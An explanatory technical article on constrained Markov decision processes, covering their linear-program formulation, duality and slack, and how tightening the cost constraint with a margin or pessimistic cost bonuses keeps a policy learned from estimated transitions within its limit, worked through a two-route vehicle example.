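# Tightened linear programs for constrained Markov decision processes: how a safety margin keeps a learned policy within its limit

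## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and how is it solved as a linear program?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, in which the decision-maker tries to maximize reward while keeping some cost, on average, within a limit. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error), which counts reward alone. Engineers use a CMDP when a single score cannot express what they want. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, give the example of a battery-powered radio that sends data packets over an unreliable channel. The radio should use little power while keeping the queue of waiting packets short on average. A sensible controller transmits at high power when the queue is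 long or the channel is good, and saves energy otherwise.

Anyone who knows the probabilities that govern such a system can compute the best policy with a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. These probabilities are usually unknown, so a learner estimates them from data, and a linear program built on the estimates can easily return a policy that breaks the real limit. The common remedy is to tighten the program by lowering the limit or inflating the costs. Why such a small change works, and how much reward it sacrifices, depends on the structure of the original program.

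### The model and its limit

The process runs for H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step it is in one of S states, and the decision-maker picks one of A actions. Action a in state s at step h earns a reward rₕ(s,a), incurs a cost cₕ(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves the process to a next state s′ with probability pₕ(s′ | s,a). The process is called "Markov" because this probability doesn't depend on earlier history. The first state comes from a probability distribution μ, which in many papers puts all its probability on one state.

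A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: for each step h and state s it gives every action a a probability πₕ(a | s). A deterministic policy always puts probability 1 on one action, and any other policy is randomised. Add up the rewards over the H steps, average over all the ways chance can turn out, and the result is the policy's expected reward, R(π). The same sum for the costs is its expected cost, C(π). With τ for the limit, the problem is to

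maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ.

A policy that meets the limit is called feasible, or safe. The limit applies to the average over runs, so a single run of a safe policy may still exceed it.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) and *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) minimise an objective cost, while other papers maximise a reward, but the difference is only a change of sign. Some papers replace the cost limit with a requirement that total utility, such as the number of packets delivered, be at least b. If the utility u of each step lies between 0 and 1, setting c = 1 − u turns that requirement into a cost limit of τ = H − b, so results for one form also apply to the other.

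A small CMDP illustrates most of what follows. A vehicle starts at a junction and can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route earns a reward of 1 but leads with probability 0.4 to a hazard, which has a cost of 1. The slow route earns 0.5 and has a cost of 0. The limit τ on expected cost is 0.2. The horizon is 2, and there are three states: the junction at step 1, and the hazard and a clear road at step 2, when no decisions remain. Always taking the fast route gives an expected reward of 1 but an expected cost of 0.4, twice the limit, while always taking the slow route meets the limit but earns only 0.5.

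### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Searching directly over policies is awkward. The chance of being in a given state at step 3 is a sum of products of the action probabilities at steps 1 and 2, so neither the expected reward nor the expected cost is linear in the policy. A change of variables removes the products. The occupancy measure of a policy is the list of numbers

qₕ(s,a) = the probability that, at step h, the process is in state s and the decision-maker takes action a.

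In these variables everything of interest is linear. The expected reward at step h is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward, and the total is the sum of that over the steps. The expected cost works the same way. What remains is to make sure that the numbers q really come from some policy, and linear equations can do that too. The whole program, in the convention of a reward to maximise, is:

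```
maximise    Σ qₕ(s,a) · rₕ(s,a)                         expected reward

subject to  Σ qₕ(s,a) · cₕ(s,a) ≤ τ                     cost limit

            Σₐ qₕ(s,a) = Σ pₕ₋₁(s | s′,a′) · qₕ₋₁(s′,a′)   flow, for every s and h = 2, …, H

            Σₐ q₁(s,a) = μ(s)                           start, for every s

            qₕ(s,a) ≥ 0                                 for every s, a and h
```

The sums in the first two lines run over all steps, states and actions, and the sum on the right of the flow equation runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The flow equation requires the probability of being in s at step h to equal the total probability of arriving in s from the step before. The start equation fixes the probabilities at step 1. The program doesn't need a separate constraint that the probabilities at each step add up to 1 because, as Efroni and colleagues point out, summing the flow equations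 over all states already gives this.

For S states, A actions and H steps, the linear program has S·A·H variables, S·H equations and one cost constraint. With 50 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that makes 4,000 variables and 1,000 equations, which ordinary software can solve easily. A second limit, such as one on fuel, adds one more constraint.

Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, dates the first linear programs of this kind, without added constraints, to 1960 papers by d'Epenoux, de Ghellinck and Manne, and treats a chapter of Derman's 1970 textbook as the starting point for the constrained problem. *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* had already recommended linear programming in 1965 for finite-horizon problems with many side constraints. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) set out the general theory, and the learning literature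 cites it for the program above.

### Reading the policy off the solution

A solver returns numbers q, and the user wants a policy. The conversion is a division:

πₕ(a | s) = qₕ(s,a) / Σ_b qₕ(s,b).

In words, the probability of action a in state s is the share of visits to s in which a is taken. The method depends on this policy having q as its occupancy measure, which follows by induction on the step. At step 1 the process is in s with probability μ(s), which by the start equation is the sum of q₁(s,a) over the actions. Multiplying by the share of a gives q₁(s,a). If the policy's occupancy measure matches q at step h − 1, then the right-hand side of the flow equation is the true probability of being in s at step h. The left-hand side is the denominator of the division, so multiplying by the share of a gives qₕ(s,a). The two therefore match over the whole horizon. Conversely, the occupancy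 measure of any policy satisfies the equations, because they only describe how probabilities move. The program therefore searches over exactly the set of policies of this kind.

The division is undefined in states that the policy never reaches, because the denominator is zero there. Singh and colleagues let the policy follow any pre-specified rule in those states. This is harmless when the true probabilities are known, but less so when they are estimated, because a state that looks unreachable in the data may be reached in practice.

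In the two-route example, let x be q₁(junction, fast). The start equation makes q₁(junction, slow) equal to 1 − x, and the flow equations put probability 0.4x on the hazard and 1 − 0.4x on the clear road. The expected reward is x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 + 0.5x, and the expected cost is 0.4x. The reward grows with x, and the limit 0.4x ≤ 0.2 requires x ≤ 0.5, so the best policy takes the fast route with probability 0.5. Its expected reward is 0.75 and its expected cost is exactly 0.2, which leaves no room for error if the hazard probability of 0.4 is only an estimate. On average, one run in five meets the hazard and incurs a cost of 1, five times the limit.

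### Processes that do not stop after H steps

Some applications have no natural last step. In the discounted version, a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much, for some discount factor γ below 1. The variables lose their step index, so there are only S·A of them, and q(s,a) becomes a discounted frequency of visits. The flow and start equations merge into one:

Σₐ q(s,a) = (1 − γ)·μ(s) + γ · Σ p(s | s′,a′) · q(s′,a′).

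It is then enough to consider stationary policies, which choose actions in each state with the same probabilities at every step. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that this holds even for countably many states and actions, although the linear program has countably many variables.

In the average-reward version, q(s,a) is the long-run fraction of time spent on each state-action pair. Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024) give the linear program for this version in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Its flow equation has no discount or starting distribution, and an extra equation makes the fractions add up to 1. Leaving out the starting distribution is safe only if it has no effect in the long run. Singh and colleagues therefore assume a unichain process, meaning that under any given stationary policy,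 the process ends up in the same group of recurring states wherever it starts.

Without that assumption, the average-reward program can lead to a poor policy. Kallenberg gives an example with three states and no constraint, in which every state can reach every other. The program puts all its weight on staying in state 3, which earns 4 per step. Its solution doesn't specify actions for states 1 and 2, and choosing them arbitrarily may keep the process in state 1 forever, earning 2 per step. With constraints, a process that has several separate recurring groups of states may have no optimal stationary policy, although an optimal policy that depends on the step still exists. The finite-horizon program avoids these problems because it includes both the start and the step number.

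### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not have one, as the two-route example shows. Of its only two deterministic policies, one is unsafe and the other, always taking the slow route, earns 0.5, a third less than the optimum of 0.75. Choosing the route by a coin toss reaches the optimum because it uses the part of the limit that the slow route leaves unused.

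The flow, start and non-negativity conditions define a solid with flat sides, whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A linear objective always has a best corner, so an unconstrained problem can be solved without randomizing. The cost limit slices through the solid and creates new corners. Each new corner lies on an edge between two old ones, so it is a weighted average of two deterministic policies' occupancy measures.

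The linear program also limits how much an optimal policy needs to randomise. *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* (Kallenberg, 1983) collects the two facts needed to show this. A linear program with a finite optimum has an optimal solution at a corner, and at a corner the columns of the constraint matrix that belong to positive variables are linearly independent. Suppose the policy reaches N combinations of state and step. The positive variables then appear only in the N flow or start equations for those combinations and in the cost constraint, so there are at most N + 1 of them. Each reached combination needs at least one positive variable, for the action taken there, so at most one combination can have a second. With a single limit, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state at one step, and between only two actions. Each further limit allows one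 more positive variable. The two-route solution has three reached combinations and four positive variables, the maximum.

Any two policies π and π′ can be blended. Before the run, the decision-maker tosses a coin once and follows π with probability w and π′ otherwise. The occupancy measure of this mixture is w·q + (1 − w)·q′, where q and q′ are the occupancy measures of π and π′. It satisfies the linear conditions because q and q′ both do, and its expected reward and cost are weighted averages of those of the two policies. A mixture is therefore safe if both policies are safe, or if one is unsafe but has a small enough weight. The optimum in the two-route example is a mixture of the second kind.

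Dividing as before turns the mixture into a single policy that chooses its actions at random along the way. This is different from averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state. If π reaches some state with probability 0.9 and turns left there, while π′ reaches it with probability 0.1 and turns right, an even mixture turns left in 90 per cent of its visits. Averaging the action probabilities would give 50 per cent, and the expected cost would no longer be the average of the two policies' costs.

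Researchers are still studying when such mixtures suffice outside the finite-horizon case. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, study the faces of the set of occupancy measures for processes that run until they enter an absorbing state. They show that finite mixtures of deterministic stationary policies suffice for these processes.

### Where Bellman's rule fails

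The usual way to solve a Markov decision process is backward induction. It works from the last step to the first, choosing in every state the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future reward. This greedy rule relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that an optimal policy is still optimal if the problem restarts from any state the policy leads to.

The rule no longer works when expected cost is limited. At the junction, choosing the action with the highest reward leads to the fast route and exceeds the limit, while allowing only actions that are safe by themselves leads to the slow route and leaves allowed cost unused. Whether an action is acceptable depends on how much cost the policy incurs everywhere else, including on branches that the current run will never enter.

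*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through a numerical version of a well-known example from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). The process starts in state x and may spend at most 0.125 of its time in bad states. With probability 0.5 it moves to a group of states where it spends 0.2 of its time in bad states and earns nothing. Otherwise it moves to state y, where the policy chooses between action a, which leads to $10 per step, and action b, which leads to $20 per step but with 0.1 of the time in bad states. Starting from x, choosing b gives 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, which exceeds the limit, so the policy must choose a. If the process starts in y instead, b gives 0.1, which is within the limit, and earns twice as much as a, so the optimal policy from x is not optimal from y.

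Chong and colleagues repair the principle by changing the limit at y. From x, half the probability goes to a branch with a frequency of 0.2, so the other half can have a frequency of at most 0.05 if the overall average is to stay within 0.125. With 0.05 as the limit at y, action a is optimal there and the principle holds again. They doubt that Haviv would be content with this, because a decision-maker who has reached y knows that the other branch can no longer happen but must still act as if it had used up part of the allowance. Haviv's own suggestion was to constrain each sample path, which removes the defect. That requirement is stricter than a limit on the expectation, and the linear program above does not enforce it.

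Chong and colleagues show that a Bellman equation holds for CMDPs if every cost is given a suitable weight, so Bura and colleagues' statement that none exists is slightly too strong. This makes little difference for computation, because the right weights depend on the whole problem and must be known before one can work backward from the last step.

### The dual variable and the slack

The price is the dual variable of the cost constraint, usually written λ. Instead of forbidding costs above the limit, let the decision-maker pay λ for each unit of cost and receive λ for each unit of the limit. The objective becomes the Lagrangian,

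L(π, λ) = R(π) + λ·(τ − C(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ ≥ 0, this is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, which backward induction solves. Any safe policy's Lagrangian score is at least its true reward, because τ − C(π) is not negative. The best Lagrangian score is therefore never below the constrained optimum, and choosing λ to minimize that best score makes the two equal. This equality is called strong duality, and it holds because CMDPs can be written as linear programs.

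In the two-route example, always taking the fast route scores 1 − 0.2λ and always taking the slow route scores 0.5 + 0.2λ. The larger of the two scores is smallest where the lines cross, at λ = 1.25. Both scores are then 0.75, the constrained optimum. At this λ, the fast route is worth 1 − 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 at the junction, the same as the slow route, so the greedy rule would accept any policy, including the unsafe one. The theorem of Chong and colleagues also requires the policy to be feasible and, when λ is positive, to use up the limit exactly. Only taking the fast route with probability 0.5 meets both conditions. The optimal λ is also the shadow price of the limit, the rate at which the best reward falls as the limit is lowered.

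The other quantity that recurs throughout the theory is the slack, or Slater constant, ζ. It measures how far below the limit the expected cost of the safest policy lies:

ζ = τ − min C(π), with the minimum over all policies.

In the example, the slow route has zero cost, so ζ = 0.2. Efroni and colleagues, for their Lagrangian algorithms, and Provodin and colleagues assume that some policy lies strictly below the limit, but not that the learner knows which one. Bura and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the learner starts with a safe baseline policy and knows its expected cost. The relevant slack is then the distance between the baseline's cost and the limit, which can be much less than ζ. For example, a baseline that takes the fast route a quarter of the time has an expected cost of 0.1, so its slack is 0.1, half of ζ.

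Slack and price are connected. Let π̄ be the safest policy and λ* the optimal price. At that price no policy scores above the optimal reward R*, so R(π̄) + λ*·ζ ≤ R*, and hence

λ* ≤ (R* − R(π̄)) / ζ.

In the example the bound is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 1.25, which equals the price. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most H, so the price is at most H/ζ. The bound grows to infinity as the slack shrinks to zero. The slack is also the most that the limit can be reduced before the program has no solution. In the two-route example, at least the slow route remains available until the reduction exceeds 0.2.

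## Why does tightening the constraint make a learned policy safe with high probability?

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities can estimate them by counting. If it took action a in state s at step h 200 times and reached s′ 30 times, it estimates pₕ(s′ | s,a) as 0.15. It likewise averages the costs and rewards it observed. The linear program then gives the best policy for the estimated model, but that policy often exceeds the real limit, even when the learner collects more data.

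### How the untightened program fails

Suppose the learner in the two-route example knows everything except the probability that the fast route leads to the hazard, which is still 0.4. The learner takes the fast route 1,000 times and estimates this probability as p̂, the share of those runs that led to the hazard. The linear program then sets the probability x of taking the fast route to the largest value that satisfies p̂x ≤ 0.2, so x = 0.2/p̂. The true expected cost of this policy is 0.4x, which exceeds 0.2 whenever p̂ is below 0.4. For instance, an estimate of 0.36 gives x = 0.556 and a true expected cost of 0.222.

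With 1,000 runs, the estimate falls below 0.4 in about 49 per cent of data sets. More data reduces how far the policy exceeds its limit, but the policy is still unsafe about half the time. When the estimate is one standard deviation too low, the true cost is 0.208 after 1,000 runs and 0.201 after 100,000.

The best policy for the estimated model usually has an estimated cost of exactly τ, so its true cost is above τ whenever the estimate is too low. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describes the same failure for any constraint in which a sample average replaces an expected value. A small estimation error can put a solution over the limit if it is close to the boundary, which is where optimisation leads. The simplest remedy Lam discusses is to add a safety margin to the constraint.

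### The good event

The proof that a margin works first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate lies within a stated distance of the true value. This is called the good event. The rest of the proof assumes that the good event has occurred and needs only ordinary algebra.

The distance comes from a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its mean. For n independent observations between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that the average is off by β or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nβ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for β gives

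β = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.043, so the estimated hazard rate is within 0.043 of the true one with probability at least 0.95.

A larger CMDP requires more estimates, and the proof needs all of them to be accurate at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of m estimates fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Allowing each estimate a failure probability of δ/m therefore keeps the total at most δ. Using δ/m instead of δ increases β only slightly, because m enters the formula for β only through a logarithm.

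Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, define the good event for a learner that acts for K episodes of H steps each. In every episode, and for every step, state and action, the estimated reward, the estimated cost and each estimated next-state probability must lie within

βₕ(s,a) = √( Z / Nₕ(s,a) ), where Z = ln(16·S²·A·H·K / δ)

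and Nₕ(s,a) is the number of earlier visits to the pair at that step. For 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the product S²·A·H·K is two billion, yet Z is only about 27. After 1,000 visits β is 0.165. Covering just one estimate would take 0.061 with the form of Hoeffding's inequality that Liu and colleagues use, which is weaker than the one above because it also allows for observations outside the range from 0 to 1.

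The number of episodes K appears in Z because the learner's own choices determine how many times it visits each pair. What it saw on earlier visits influences whether it returns, so a bound for a fixed number of visits n doesn't apply directly. Liu and colleagues instead imagine that K outcomes for each pair are listed in advance and that the learner reads the next one at each visit. They bound the average of the first n outcomes for every n up to K, so the bound holds however many visits the learner makes.

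### Why a margin gives a safe policy

Let Ĉ(π) be the expected cost of policy π in the estimated model. Suppose that, on the good event, Ĉ(π) and the true cost C(π) differ by at most e for every policy. The tightened program lowers the limit by a margin Δ:

maximise R̂(π) subject to Ĉ(π) ≤ τ − Δ,

where R̂(π) is the estimated reward. If Δ ≥ e, any policy that satisfies the constraint has

C(π) ≤ Ĉ(π) + e ≤ τ − Δ + e ≤ τ.

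Every policy that the tightened program allows is therefore safe in the real process, even if it is far from optimal. The argument doesn't depend on the estimated rewards, so bad reward estimates can reduce the reward but can't make the policy unsafe. The same is true of stopping the solver early, as long as the policy it returns is within the lowered limit.

The program must also have a solution. Let π̄ be the safest policy, whose true cost is τ − ζ, where ζ is the slack. On the good event its estimated cost is at most τ − ζ + e, and this is within the lowered limit whenever

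Δ + e ≤ ζ.

With the smallest allowed margin, Δ = e, the error bound e can be at most half the slack ζ. The error counts twice because the margin has to cover underestimated costs, and the safest policy's cost may also be overestimated. With a known model, Δ ≤ ζ would be enough for the tightened program to have a solution.

Suppose that in the two-route example the slow route also meets the hazard, with probability 0.19, and that the learner tries it 1,000 times. The slack is then only 0.01, since the limit is 0.2. In about one data set in five, the estimated cost of the slow route exceeds the limit, and even the untightened program has no solution. With a margin of 0.043, the program almost never has a solution. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, point out that this problem never arises in learning without constraints, because an estimated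 model without limits always has a best policy.

The margin can also cover errors that don't come from estimation. For long-run average rewards, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) aims for strict feasibility, meaning the returned policy may not exceed the limit at all. It sets the margin at εζ/32, where ε is the reward the user is willing to lose, and allows an optimisation error of εζ/128. It also approximates the long-run average by a discounted total with a discount factor close to 1. The proof above still works as long as Δ is at least the sum of all the gaps between the cost in the program and the true cost.

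### Why the bound must cover a policy chosen from the same data

The proof assumed an error of at most e for every policy, not just the one the program returns, because a bound for a single policy is valid only if someone fixes that policy before seeing the data. The program instead uses the data to choose a policy with low estimated cost and high estimated reward. Among many policies with the same true cost, it tends to pick one whose estimated cost is too low.

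Suppose there are 100 fast routes instead of one, each with a reward of 1 and a hazard probability of 0.4, and the learner tries each of them 1,000 times. For a route chosen in advance, the estimated hazard probability has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being more than 0.043 too low. But the program uses only the route with the lowest of the 100 estimates, which is typically about 0.36. This estimate has about a 25 per cent chance of being more than 0.043 too low, in which case adding 0.043 still gives less than 0.4 and the resulting policy is unsafe. Requiring the bound to hold for all 100 routes at once removes the problem, and by the union bound it raises β only from 0.043 to 0.064.

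Listing policies in this way becomes impractical in larger problems. With 50 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, a deterministic policy assigns one of 4 actions to each of 1,000 state-step pairs, so there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ such policies, a 603-digit number. The good event doesn't require this list because it concerns only the table of estimates, which has 200,000 next-state probabilities. Every policy's estimated cost is calculated from this table, so if the whole table is accurate, the estimated costs are accurate for all policies, including one that the learner chooses using the table.

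Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use the same idea for a stricter constraint, which limits the probability that the total cost of a run is too high. They build one confidence set for the next-state probabilities of each state-action pair and reuse it at every step. Their safety test then holds for every policy at once, with no union bound over policies. Testing the chosen policy on fresh data would require a bound for only that policy, but if it failed, the test samples would not directly certify another.

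### From errors in the estimates to errors in the cost

The remaining step is to find e. An error of β in each table entry can grow into a much larger error in a policy's cost, because a wrong transition probability at an early step affects where the process goes afterwards. The value difference lemma accounts for this growth. Liu and colleagues take the lemma from *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017).

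Fix a policy. Let Vₕ(s) be its true expected cost from step h to the end if the process is in state s at step h, and let V̂ₕ(s) be the same quantity in the estimated model. For an action a taken in s at step h, the gap between the estimated and the true cost from then on is

(ĉₕ + Σ p̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁) − (cₕ + Σ pₕVₕ₊₁),

where the sums run over next states s′. Subtract Σ p̂ₕVₕ₊₁ and add it back. The gap becomes

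(ĉₕ − cₕ) + Σ (p̂ₕ − pₕ)Vₕ₊₁ + Σ p̂ₕ(V̂ₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁).

The last sum is the same kind of gap one step later, averaged over the estimated transitions. Replace it by its own three parts, and continue until the final step, after which no cost remains. The result is

Ĉ(π) − C(π) = Ê[ Σₕ ( ĉₕ − cₕ + Σ (p̂ₕ − pₕ)Vₕ₊₁ ) ],

where Ê is the average over runs of π in the estimated model. The total error is thus a sum of one-step errors. Each consists of the mistake in the immediate cost and the mistake in the transition probabilities, weighted by the future cost of the states they lead to. In the two-route example the only mistake is in the hazard rate and the future cost of the hazard is 1, so the error is x(p̂ − 0.4).

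Results of this type are also called simulation lemmas. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents one that compares a single policy's value in two models and splits the difference into per-step errors. The best-known version for discounted problems adds up worst cases, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) explains that it can greatly overstate the error because it eventually counts more probability as misplaced than there is in total. With a discount factor of 0.99, correct costs and a transition error of 0.05, this version gives an error bound of about 248, although no policy can incur a total cost above 100.

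The lemma indicates how much to add to each estimated cost. Liu and colleagues define the pessimistic cost as

c⁺ₕ(s,a) = ĉₕ(s,a) + (1 + H·S)·βₕ(s,a).

On the good event, ĉ is at most β below c, so c⁺ exceeds the true cost by at least H·S·β. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can lower the estimate by at most H·S·β, because there are S next states, each probability is off by at most β, and no future cost is greater than H. Every term in the lemma is therefore at least zero when c⁺ replaces ĉ. This means that the pessimistic cost of the whole policy in the estimated model, C⁺(π), is at least C(π) for every π, so any policy with C⁺(π) ≤ τ is safe.

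*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explains why the bonus must cover more than errors in the costs. Even if the learner overestimates the cost of every state and action, its model may predict too few visits to the high-cost ones. The two-route learner knows all the costs exactly, so a bonus for cost errors alone would be zero, and its policy would be unsafe half the time. The H·S part of the bonus accounts for this error in predicted visits.

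The guarantee also covers states that look unreachable in the data, for which the linear program sets no actions. The bonus on the state-action pair that leads to such a state already allows for a future cost of H, the largest possible, so the guarantee holds whatever the policy does after reaching it.

This generality makes the bonus very large. In the two-route example, H is 2 and S is 3, so the formula adds 7β, or 0.30 if β is 0.043. If the learner has no special knowledge of the slow route and must add this amount at both steps, the pessimistic cost of the slow route is at least 0.60, three times the limit, and the program has no solution. In the CMDP with 50 states, the bonus after 1,000 visits is about 165, even though a step can't cost more than 1. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, follows a known safe policy until it has enough data for its program to have a solution. Much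 of the later research aims to make the bonus smaller.

### Where to put the margin

Lowering the limit and inflating the costs both make the learned policy safe, but they can give different policies. The table below compares them in the two-route example for an estimated hazard rate of 0.36, which is unlucky but within the error bound of 0.043.

| Program | Constraint | Probability of fast route | Expected reward | True expected cost |
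|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.36x ≤ 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.778 | 0.222 |
| Lower the limit by 0.043 | 0.36x ≤ 0.157 | 0.436 | 0.718 | 0.174 |
| Raise the hazard rate by 0.043 | 0.403x ≤ 0.2 | 0.496 | 0.748 | 0.199 |
| True hazard rate | 0.4x ≤ 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.200 |

Raising the hazard rate here is equivalent to adding 0.043 to the cost of the fast action at the junction. This works better than lowering the limit because the added cost counts only when the vehicle takes the fast route. Lowering the limit sets aside 0.043 for every policy, which is the possible error for a policy that always takes the fast route. For a policy that takes it with probability 0.436, the estimated cost can be wrong by at most 0.436 × 0.043, or 0.019, so more than half of the margin is unnecessary.

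Inflating the costs has no advantage over lowering the limit if all bonuses are equal. Adding the same amount b to every cost raises the total cost of every policy by H·b, which has the same effect as lowering the limit by H·b. Inflating the costs is better when the learner has much more data on some state-action pairs than on others. This is usual when the learner gathers data by acting, since it visits some pairs often and others rarely.

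In general stochastic optimisation, Lam likewise objects that a single margin penalises solutions whose cost varies little. Lam instead proposes a margin proportional to each solution's standard error, but this can make an easy problem intractable. Cost bonuses in a CMDP avoid this drawback because their total is linear in the occupancy measure, so the problem is still a linear program of the same size.

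A learner can also leave the limit and the costs alone and require the policy to be safe in every model that fits the data. If this confidence set contains the true model, a policy that meets the requirement is truly safe. In the two-route example the set contains hazard rates from 0.317 to 0.403, and the worst rate, 0.403, gives the same result as the third row of the table. In larger problems this approach allows at least as many policies as the pessimistic costs do. By the value difference lemma, C⁺(π) is at least as high as the cost of π in any model within the error bounds, so a policy that passes the test with pessimistic costs is safe in all of those models.

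Optimizing against the worst model is computationally difficult because that model depends on the policy. No single set of flow equations covers every policy, and the worst-case cost is not linear in one occupancy measure. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies CMDPs in which both the reward and the costs are evaluated in the worst case. For many common confidence sets, one can still compute the worst-case value of a given policy efficiently. But the paper constructs an example with two states, two actions and one uncertain transition probability in which strong duality fails, so the Lagrangian score stays above the constrained optimum even at the best multiplier λ. Methods that search for the best λ may still converge, but the usual proof that they find the optimum no longer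 applies.

A confidence set for the whole model can also be larger than necessary. Lam tested this on a shop's expected loss under random demand, with 30 observations and a fixed order quantity. Lam built sets meant to contain the true demand distribution with 95 per cent probability and calculated the range of expected losses that each set allowed. The range contained the true expected loss in 99.6 to 100 per cent of 1,000 repetitions. Lam then used smaller sets, sized for one unknown number instead of a whole distribution. These are less likely to contain the true distribution, but their ranges contained the true expected loss at close to the intended 95 per cent rate. Safety depends on estimating the cost accurately, and many model errors hardly affect the cost.

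HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues search a confidence set for the opposite purpose. Their algorithm chooses a policy and a model together, and the policy only has to be safe in the chosen model. Since the set probably contains the true model, and some policy is safe in the true model, the program very likely has a solution. In the two-route example, the algorithm would use the lowest plausible hazard rate, 0.317, and choose a policy that takes the fast route with probability 0.631, at a true cost of 0.252. More data brings the policy's cost down toward the limit from above. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues guarantee relaxed feasibility, meaning that the cost exceeds the limit by at most a chosen ε.

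### What the probability 1 − δ refers to

The probability 1 − δ is over the random data the learner collects. If many learners each take the fast route 1,000 times and then solve the program with the raised hazard rate, their estimates and policies will differ. The theorem guarantees that, on average, at least 95 in 100 of them end up with a safe policy. The actual figure is about 99.7, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution on values between 0 and 1 and is loose for this one. Once a learner has its data, its policy is either safe or unsafe, and the learner can't tell from the same data whether the good event occurred.

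About one run in five still meets the hazard under the safe policy in the third row of the table, so the 95 per cent guarantee does not mean that 95 per cent of runs avoid it. Lu and Yi also constrain individual runs, so they need two separate probabilities: the share of runs that may exceed the cost budget, and the probability that the learner misjudges that share because its data are unrepresentative.

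For a learner that changes its policy after every episode, Liu and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policies of all K episodes are safe. If the good event fails, the guarantee doesn't limit the true cost, which may be far above τ. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes failure rarer and raises the error bound in the two-route example from 0.043 to only 0.062.

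If the tightened program has no solution, Lu and Yi's algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of a policy. The probability of returning an unsafe policy is still at most δ, but this bound counts unresolved cases as successes. If only one data set in ten led to a policy, a δ of 0.05 would allow up to half of the returned policies to be unsafe. Lu and Yi avoid this by proving that the algorithm returns a safe policy with high probability when there is enough data and some policy satisfies the constraint by a margin.

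The guarantee also assumes that the data come from the process in which the policy will run. Ma and colleagues mention robots whose equipment ages or breaks down. A margin calculated from last year's data covers the sampling error in the estimates of last year's transition probabilities, and it shrinks as data accumulate even if the robot has changed. Protecting against such changes requires a set of models that reflects how much the process might change, which the data alone can't supply.

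### Earlier uses in optimisation and control

Tightening is much older than its use in learning CMDPs. In 1959, Charnes and Cooper introduced chance-constrained programming, in which a constraint must hold with a given probability. According to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), Sen proposed in 1992 to replace that probability with the share of sampled cases that meet the constraint, and Luedtke and Ahmed added rigorous results in 2008. *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (2022) describes two ways to make their program stricter than the real requirement: allowing fewer violations, and requiring the other samples to satisfy the constraint with a margin. *Sample average approximation with heavier tails I* (2017) comes closest to the argument for CMDPs. It shows that if a convex problem has slack,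 solving it on a slightly shrunken feasible set gives exact feasibility with high probability. Engineers also use tightening in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead and carries out only the first. In *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2015), Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues split the predicted state of a linear system into a planned part and a random error. They prove that the real state meets a chance constraint exactly when the planned part meets a suitably tightened one. Choosing the margin is harder if the distribution of the error is unknown. In *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2023), Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche note that margins based on Chebyshev's inequality are safe but often too large, and they learn the margins while the controller runs. The margin in a learned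 CMDP covers estimation errors, so it can shrink towards zero as the learner gathers data, whereas the margin in these control problems covers random disturbances, which remain even with a perfect model of the system.

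## How much reward does a safety margin cost?

A margin makes the learned policy safe by excluding policies close to the limit, which usually include the best one. The lost reward depends mostly on the ratio of the margin to the slack. With a known model, a margin equal to a tenth of the slack reduces the reward by at most a tenth of the optimal policy's reward advantage over the safest policy.

### Mixing in a safe policy

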